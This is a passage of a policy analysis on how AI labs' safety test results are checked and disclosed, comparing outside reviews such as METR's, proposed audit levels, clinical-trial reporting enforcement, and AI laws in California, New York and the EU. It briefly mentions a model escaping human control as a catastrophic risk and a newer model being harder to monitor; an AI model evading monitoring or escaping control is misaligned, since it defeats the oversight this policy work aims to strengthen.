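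The most revealing of these reviews concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had saturated most of its tests. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at that answer. Five of the 16 employees had at first answered differently, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question afterwards, so Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while thinking there was a 40 percent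 chance that the model could do the job.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating research. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR was reviewing Anthropic's reasoning, but it also caught one inaccurate result because Anthropic had shared details of the survey that weren't public. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another of the corrected version it expected, so readers can still see the error.

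Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove sensitive passages, though METR could have told readers that passages had been removed. Anthropic did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. It is unclear whether Anthropic paid for the review.

The review was also slow. METR began on March 6, 2026, and published its findings on May 8 (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. Outside review isn't guaranteed, either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

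METR had better terms that same spring for a broader project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR test internal models and see private evidence. METR (2026) wrote that the companies could decide which of that evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. It added that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether the missing material matters while revealing little to a lab's competitors.

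### Government institutes

The British and US governments each have an institute that tests new models, often before release. OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with both institutes in August 2024, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The report says OpenAI includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

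These institutes mostly run new tests as well. Some of their work has found problems that developers fixed before launch. The governments presumably pay for this work, which removes one conflict of interest. But the labs can withdraw from the agreements, and it is unclear who decides the scope of each test or whether a lab can prevent an institute from publishing.

### AVERI's proposal

None of these checks compares everything a lab ran with everything it published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme with four levels of audit that would come closer. The paper was written for AVERI, a nonprofit that OpenAI's former policy chief founded to promote independent audits.

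| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps, mostly taking the company at its word |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results |
| 3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate, well-resourced deception |

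Fortune (2026) pointed out that the first level resembles the outside testing labs already use. Brundage and colleagues count METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level. Auditors can detect cherry-picking only from the second level up, where they repeat a sample of the lab's internal tests, read samples of its logs and interview staff from several departments. At the second level, they still assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At the highest levels, they would also search computing records for models the company hadn't mentioned, and employees could report omissions confidentially.

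Under the proposal, auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the scope if they found something worrying. The lab could correct factual errors and have sensitive details removed from the public version. The proposal is weakest on payment because, at the lower levels, it would let labs pay their own auditors. It acknowledges that this has caused trouble in other industries and calls for urgent work on alternatives. A central fund like Gujarat's is an obvious candidate.

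| Check | Kind | Who chose the scope | Who could block publication | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's external testing | New tests, some reviews of reasoning | OpenAI chose subjects, testers chose methods | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless testers declined |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other | New tests | Each company for its own tests | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR's review on automated research | Review of reasoning | Anthropic made the claims, METR chose which to assess | Anthropic | Unclear |
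| METR's four-company report | New tests and a review of private evidence | Apparently METR | Companies could withhold private evidence only | Unclear |
| Government institutes | Mostly new tests | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably governments |
| AVERI's second level (proposed) | All three kinds of audit | The auditor | Company could have sensitive details removed | Possibly the company |

### Security, cost and confidentiality

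Labs have reason to worry about giving outside auditors access. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, and a version without safeguards could help criminals. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants auditors to receive only the information they need and to prove that they can protect it.

A completeness audit can meet that condition fairly easily. The auditor needs to know what the lab ran, when, on which version and with what score, but doesn't need the model or its training data. The auditor could read the logs on the lab's computers, at its premises, and take away only notes. An accuracy audit requires more, because someone has to run the model. The lab can host it while the auditor sends prompts, though the lab then shouldn't keep the prompts or train on them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried out software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on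 small systems that customers don't use.

Another fair objection is that audits take too many resources. The forum points out that rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing power and that qualified testers are scarce. COMPare's researchers needed one to seven hours to check one medical trial against public documents, and checking an AI test could take much longer. But auditing only a sample of results reduces the work. If each result took one person a week, a team of six could check 22 results in under a month. A large lab can manage that once or twice a year. A small one might struggle, and a voluntary system would put the whole burden on the labs willing to take part.

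The shortage of testers is harder to solve with money. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than about 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audits only leading AI labs would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few of them. To avoid depending on one lab, the firm could take on other kinds of clients or be paid from a common fund.

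Confidentiality justifies removing some details from an audit report, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, but not giving the lab a veto over the whole report. An auditor checking for completeness could publish a finding as short as "Of 140 registered results, the lab published 131 on time and six late, and three are missing." That wouldn't help competitors or criminals, and the lab could add an explanation for the missing three.

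## Legal duties and penalties

An auditor who finds missing results can report the gap but can't make the lab release them. Forcing their release takes a law and someone willing to enforce it. Clinical trials show that such a law can go unenforced. US law lets the FDA fine trial sponsors for missing results, but according to TranspariMED, the agency had not imposed any fines by November 2026.

### The FDA's unused fines

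The law sets the maximum fine at $10,000 a day. Inflation adjustments had raised it to $14,724 per study per day by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of US academic centers. A sponsor that stayed in violation for a year could owe about $5.4 million for one trial.

The FDA has to go through several steps before it can collect anything:

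1. It sends a Pre-Notice, a letter warning the sponsor that it will check the trial's record again after 30 days.
2. If the results are still missing, it can issue a Notice of Noncompliance, which is a formal finding that the sponsor broke the law.
3. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem within another 30 days, the FDA can seek a fine. It can also ask for an injunction or a criminal prosecution.

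The agency rarely starts this process. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted 232 Pre-Notices in 13 years and eight Notices of Noncompliance since 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reported that the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October 2026. At 232 Pre-Notices every 13 years, the agency would need about 170 years to send one for each of the 3,000 trials it believed were missing results in March 2026.

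In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The FDA (2024) refused to commit to either. One reason was that staff had to confirm by hand that the law covers each trial. To impose a fine, the agency would also have to prove the violation before an administrative law judge, and the sponsor could then appeal twice. The agency preferred to spend its limited staff time on work with a more direct effect on public health.

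Those obstacles are real, and *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) points out that Congress made them worse by giving the FDA new duties without new money. But they don't explain all of the agency's choices. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained all 58 Pre-Notices the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021 and found that none went to a federal agency, although government sponsors had the worst record of reporting on time.

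### Letters work better than their legal force suggests

Of those 58 Pre-Notices, 57 concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90 percent of the recipients had reported, and those who reported after getting the letter took a median of about three weeks. The first three sponsors to receive a full Notice of Noncompliance all reported within a month. In December 2023, Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that over 90 percent of more than 100 Pre-Notices had led sponsors to fix the problem.

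Neither count has a comparison group, so some of these sponsors might have reported anyway. A randomized trial by Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014), which Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025) cite in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, gives a more reliable but smaller estimate. After six months, researchers emailed about their legal duty had posted results for 24 percent of trials, compared with 14 percent for those not emailed.

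Franzen and colleagues had even less success at a Berlin university hospital. They sent 92 investigators individual report cards on the transparency of 155 trials. A year later, only one of the trials had newly posted summary results. The trials had ended at least four years earlier, which may be part of the reason, but the report cards also carried no threat. In a letter, the FDA names one trial and describes what it may do next, and sponsors probably take that more seriously, even if they know the agency has never fined anyone.

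European regulators have contacted sponsors on a much larger scale. In early 2018, sponsors had reported results for 49.5 percent of the EU trials whose results were due. The European Medicines Agency then began emailing investigators with overdue results, and by July 2022 the share had reached 83.6 percent, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*. The agency had no power to fine them. Belgium's regulator contacted the sponsors of 577 unreported trials and got results for 258.

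Some of that rise would have happened without the emails, since sponsors had four more years to catch up and campaigners were also pressing them. But differences between countries suggest that contact helped. Regulators in France and Italy did little, and 12 of the 15 large sponsors with poor records were in those two countries.

Newer EU rules require results from trials begun since 2022 and let national regulators punish sponsors that don't comply. Maximum fines range from €25,000 in Germany to €250,000 in Belgium. In 2026, TranspariMED asked in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* when a regulator would impose the first one. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) shows that regulators had only recently started sending direct emails as well as reminders inside the new system. Reporting was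 good when Europe relied on reminders without fines but poor under the newer rules, whose fines had not been used, though the newer trials have also had less time to report.

The FDA tried the European approach on March 30, 2026, when it emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It asked them to check their own compliance and did not rule on each trial itself. TranspariMED, which had suggested this, expects the emails to bring in hundreds of results and plans to publish the names of those who still don't report. Christopher Morten, a law professor who worked on the petition for more enforcement, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

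The effect of public naming alone is harder to judge. The FDA has posted its Pre-Notices online since December 2023, and the National Institutes of Health marked one company's registry entry "FDAAA 801 Violation". In both cases the sponsor was named and threatened with a fine at about the same time, so the effect of naming can't be separated from the effect of the threat.

AI regulators would have a big advantage over the FDA because there are only a few leading laboratories. An official could check every major launch by hand and write to the company the next day. A letter will work best on a company that forgot to report. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two lawyers say that sponsors may simply forget reporting deadlines. A laboratory that is hiding a damaging result would need a stronger reason to publish it.

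### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)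 explains.

SB 53 requires companies to publish certain information about a frontier model by launch day, a deadline that didn't exist in 2025. Grok 4.5's model card is dated six days after launch. If Grok 4.5 is a frontier model under the law, the card came too late to comply, and SpaceXAI needed to have published the required information elsewhere by launch day. A limited preview counts as a release unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can't postpone its report indefinitely by calling a product a preview.

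SB 53's biggest limitation is its focus on catastrophic risks. These are risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. Most results on a safety results page concern other harms, so a lab could leave out a bad score on self-harm, disordered eating or hateful content without breaking SB 53.

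For catastrophic risks, the law covers some omissions. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about these risks, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a laboratory runs five tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons, gets an alarming result on one and summarizes only the other four. It would have left out a result the law requires and probably misled readers. But if it never adopted the fifth test as part of its framework, its lawyers could argue that it didn't have to report the result.

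SB 53 has no rule about changing a metric. A company that replaced its test of hacking ability would have to explain the change only if it materially altered the company's framework or made a statement misleading. The law also doesn't require a version history for a transparency report. It is stricter about redactions. A company that removes sensitive information must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

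Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could cover a model the company never releases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public has no right to see them.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. Fines for overdue clinical trial results can pass that amount after 68 days. If publishing a bad result would cost a lab $50 million in sales, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it from withholding the result, even if the fine were certain, but the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit might.

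### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, because she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the revisions on March 27, 2026. They bring the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

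New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish reports on new models and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as in California. Like California's law, the act focuses on catastrophic risk and doesn't specifically address changed metrics.

The main difference is that New York can add detail later. The act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Without a new law, that office could try to require a list of all the tests behind a published summary, or a dated explanation when a company replaces that summary. A company might challenge such a rule as going beyond the act.

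### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce any serious risks. Developers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

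The EU AI Act doesn't itself require a public page of safety results. The closest provision is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company gives the AI Office a detailed Model Report when it releases a model. The company has to publish a summary, with a high-level description of the results, only if that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

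The code is stricter about updates than either American law. A company has to revise the Model Report when something important changes, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Each revision needs a version number, a date and a changelog of what changed and why. These records would reveal many silent revisions and switched metrics to the AI Office, but not to the public, which sees only the summary.

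| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | A framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where necessary to manage serious risks |
| When it updates | With each new or substantially modified model, and yearly for the framework | Much the same | After important changes, and usually every six months for top models |
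| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or the company's framework | Largely follows California | Fines for misleading the Commission |
| Missing results | Covered for required risk assessments | Largely follows California | Fines for incomplete answers to the Commission |
| Changed metrics | No specific rule | No specific rule yet | Explained to the AI Office in a changelog |
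| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Under European law, a company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined $900 million. The same fines apply if a company gives the Commission "incomplete" information in response to a formal request. This is the closest any of these laws comes to punishing omission itself, but it applies only if the Commission's request covers the omitted information.

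### General law on deception

Older laws against deceiving customers and investors cover subjects that the AI statutes leave out. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices of any kind. Under its 1983 policy, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

If a laboratory advertised a model as its safest ever for people in distress but left out its own finding that the model did worse on self-harm, the FTC would have a plausible case. The case would be much weaker if the laboratory had said nothing on the subject, so the law gives companies some reason to make fewer and vaguer claims. A first offense usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

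In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither report suggests that the FTC suspects either company of hiding test results, but the agency could compare internal documents about safeguards with what the companies told the public, which outsiders have had no other way to do.

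Investors have a more precise rule about metrics. In *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2020), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed the numbers that companies choose to report alongside their accounts, such as monthly users. A company should define each metric and explain how it calculates it. If it changes the method, it should consider disclosing four things, as far as they are material:

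- how the new calculation or presentation differs from the old one
- why the company changed it
- how the change affects the current figures and earlier ones
- any other differences that readers would need to know about to understand the figures

If a change is big enough, the company should also consider recalculating its earlier figures. Readers needed something very close to this when OpenAI renamed its main metric for forbidden content in September.

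The guidance applies to the discussion of results in a company's official filings, so it wouldn't automatically cover a safety results page. It will matter more once a laboratory sells shares to the public, as OpenAI has been preparing to do, because the laboratory must then file regular reports. If it uses safety scores in those reports to explain its business, it should treat them like any other metric. Even then, the SEC only tells companies to "consider" these disclosures, and a laboratory could decide that a change to a jailbreak test isn't material to investors.

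The broader ban on securities fraud can also cover statements on a company's website. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the ban's main provision on misleading statements. The omission must turn something the company said into a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Showing four improvements on a results page while hiding eight declines might be a half-truth, but having no section on self-harm probably isn't.

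### The case against mandates

A duty to publish can discourage testing, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). The effect appears in the earlier example, where readers think there is an even chance that a laboratory has run a test. Without a duty to publish, a laboratory that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so readers credit it with 0.586 on average, compared with 0.414 for a laboratory that doesn't test. Testing therefore raises a laboratory's average standing by about 0.17.

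If a law makes every laboratory publish any result it has, and readers trust the law to work, readers take silence to mean that the laboratory didn't test, and they assume the average score of 0.5. A laboratory that tests also gets 0.5 on average, because it has to publish the bad scores along with the good. It gains nothing by testing and still has to pay for it.

A mandate to publish results wouldn't stop testing altogether, because laboratories have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before their customers do. It would most discourage tests that a laboratory expects to go badly and can do without. A law could prevent this by requiring laboratories to run some tests as well as publish the results, as the AI Act does in general terms.

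A law that names particular tests becomes less useful once models score near the maximum on them. If a legislature had required one of OpenAI's prompt injection tests in 2025, it would now be receiving near-perfect scores, and amending a statute takes much longer than amending a registered plan. Clinical trial law avoids this problem by letting sponsors choose what to measure, as long as they register and report it. A law on AI results could do the same and let labs make dated amendments to their plans.

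Legal liability can also make honest companies say less. OpenAI volunteered that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and a cautious lawyer might have advised a shorter statement. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that risk. Legislators could reduce it further by penalizing a missing result more heavily than an honest mistake in a published one.

Clinical trials lend some support to the objection that rules favor incumbents, since the most experienced sponsors were far more likely to report on time. A large laboratory can hire a compliance team more easily than a new one can. SB 53 deals with this by exempting companies below $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties. However, the legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need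 further laws.

This dispute became more prominent in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", by which he meant that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

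Suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes rules for its own industry, especially rules that could slow down competitors. It is less warranted for the proposed rules on disclosure and outside testing, because those would expose Anthropic's own results to people it doesn't control. Much would depend on who appointed the evaluators, whether they could see the logs of every test, and whether the lab could veto their reports.
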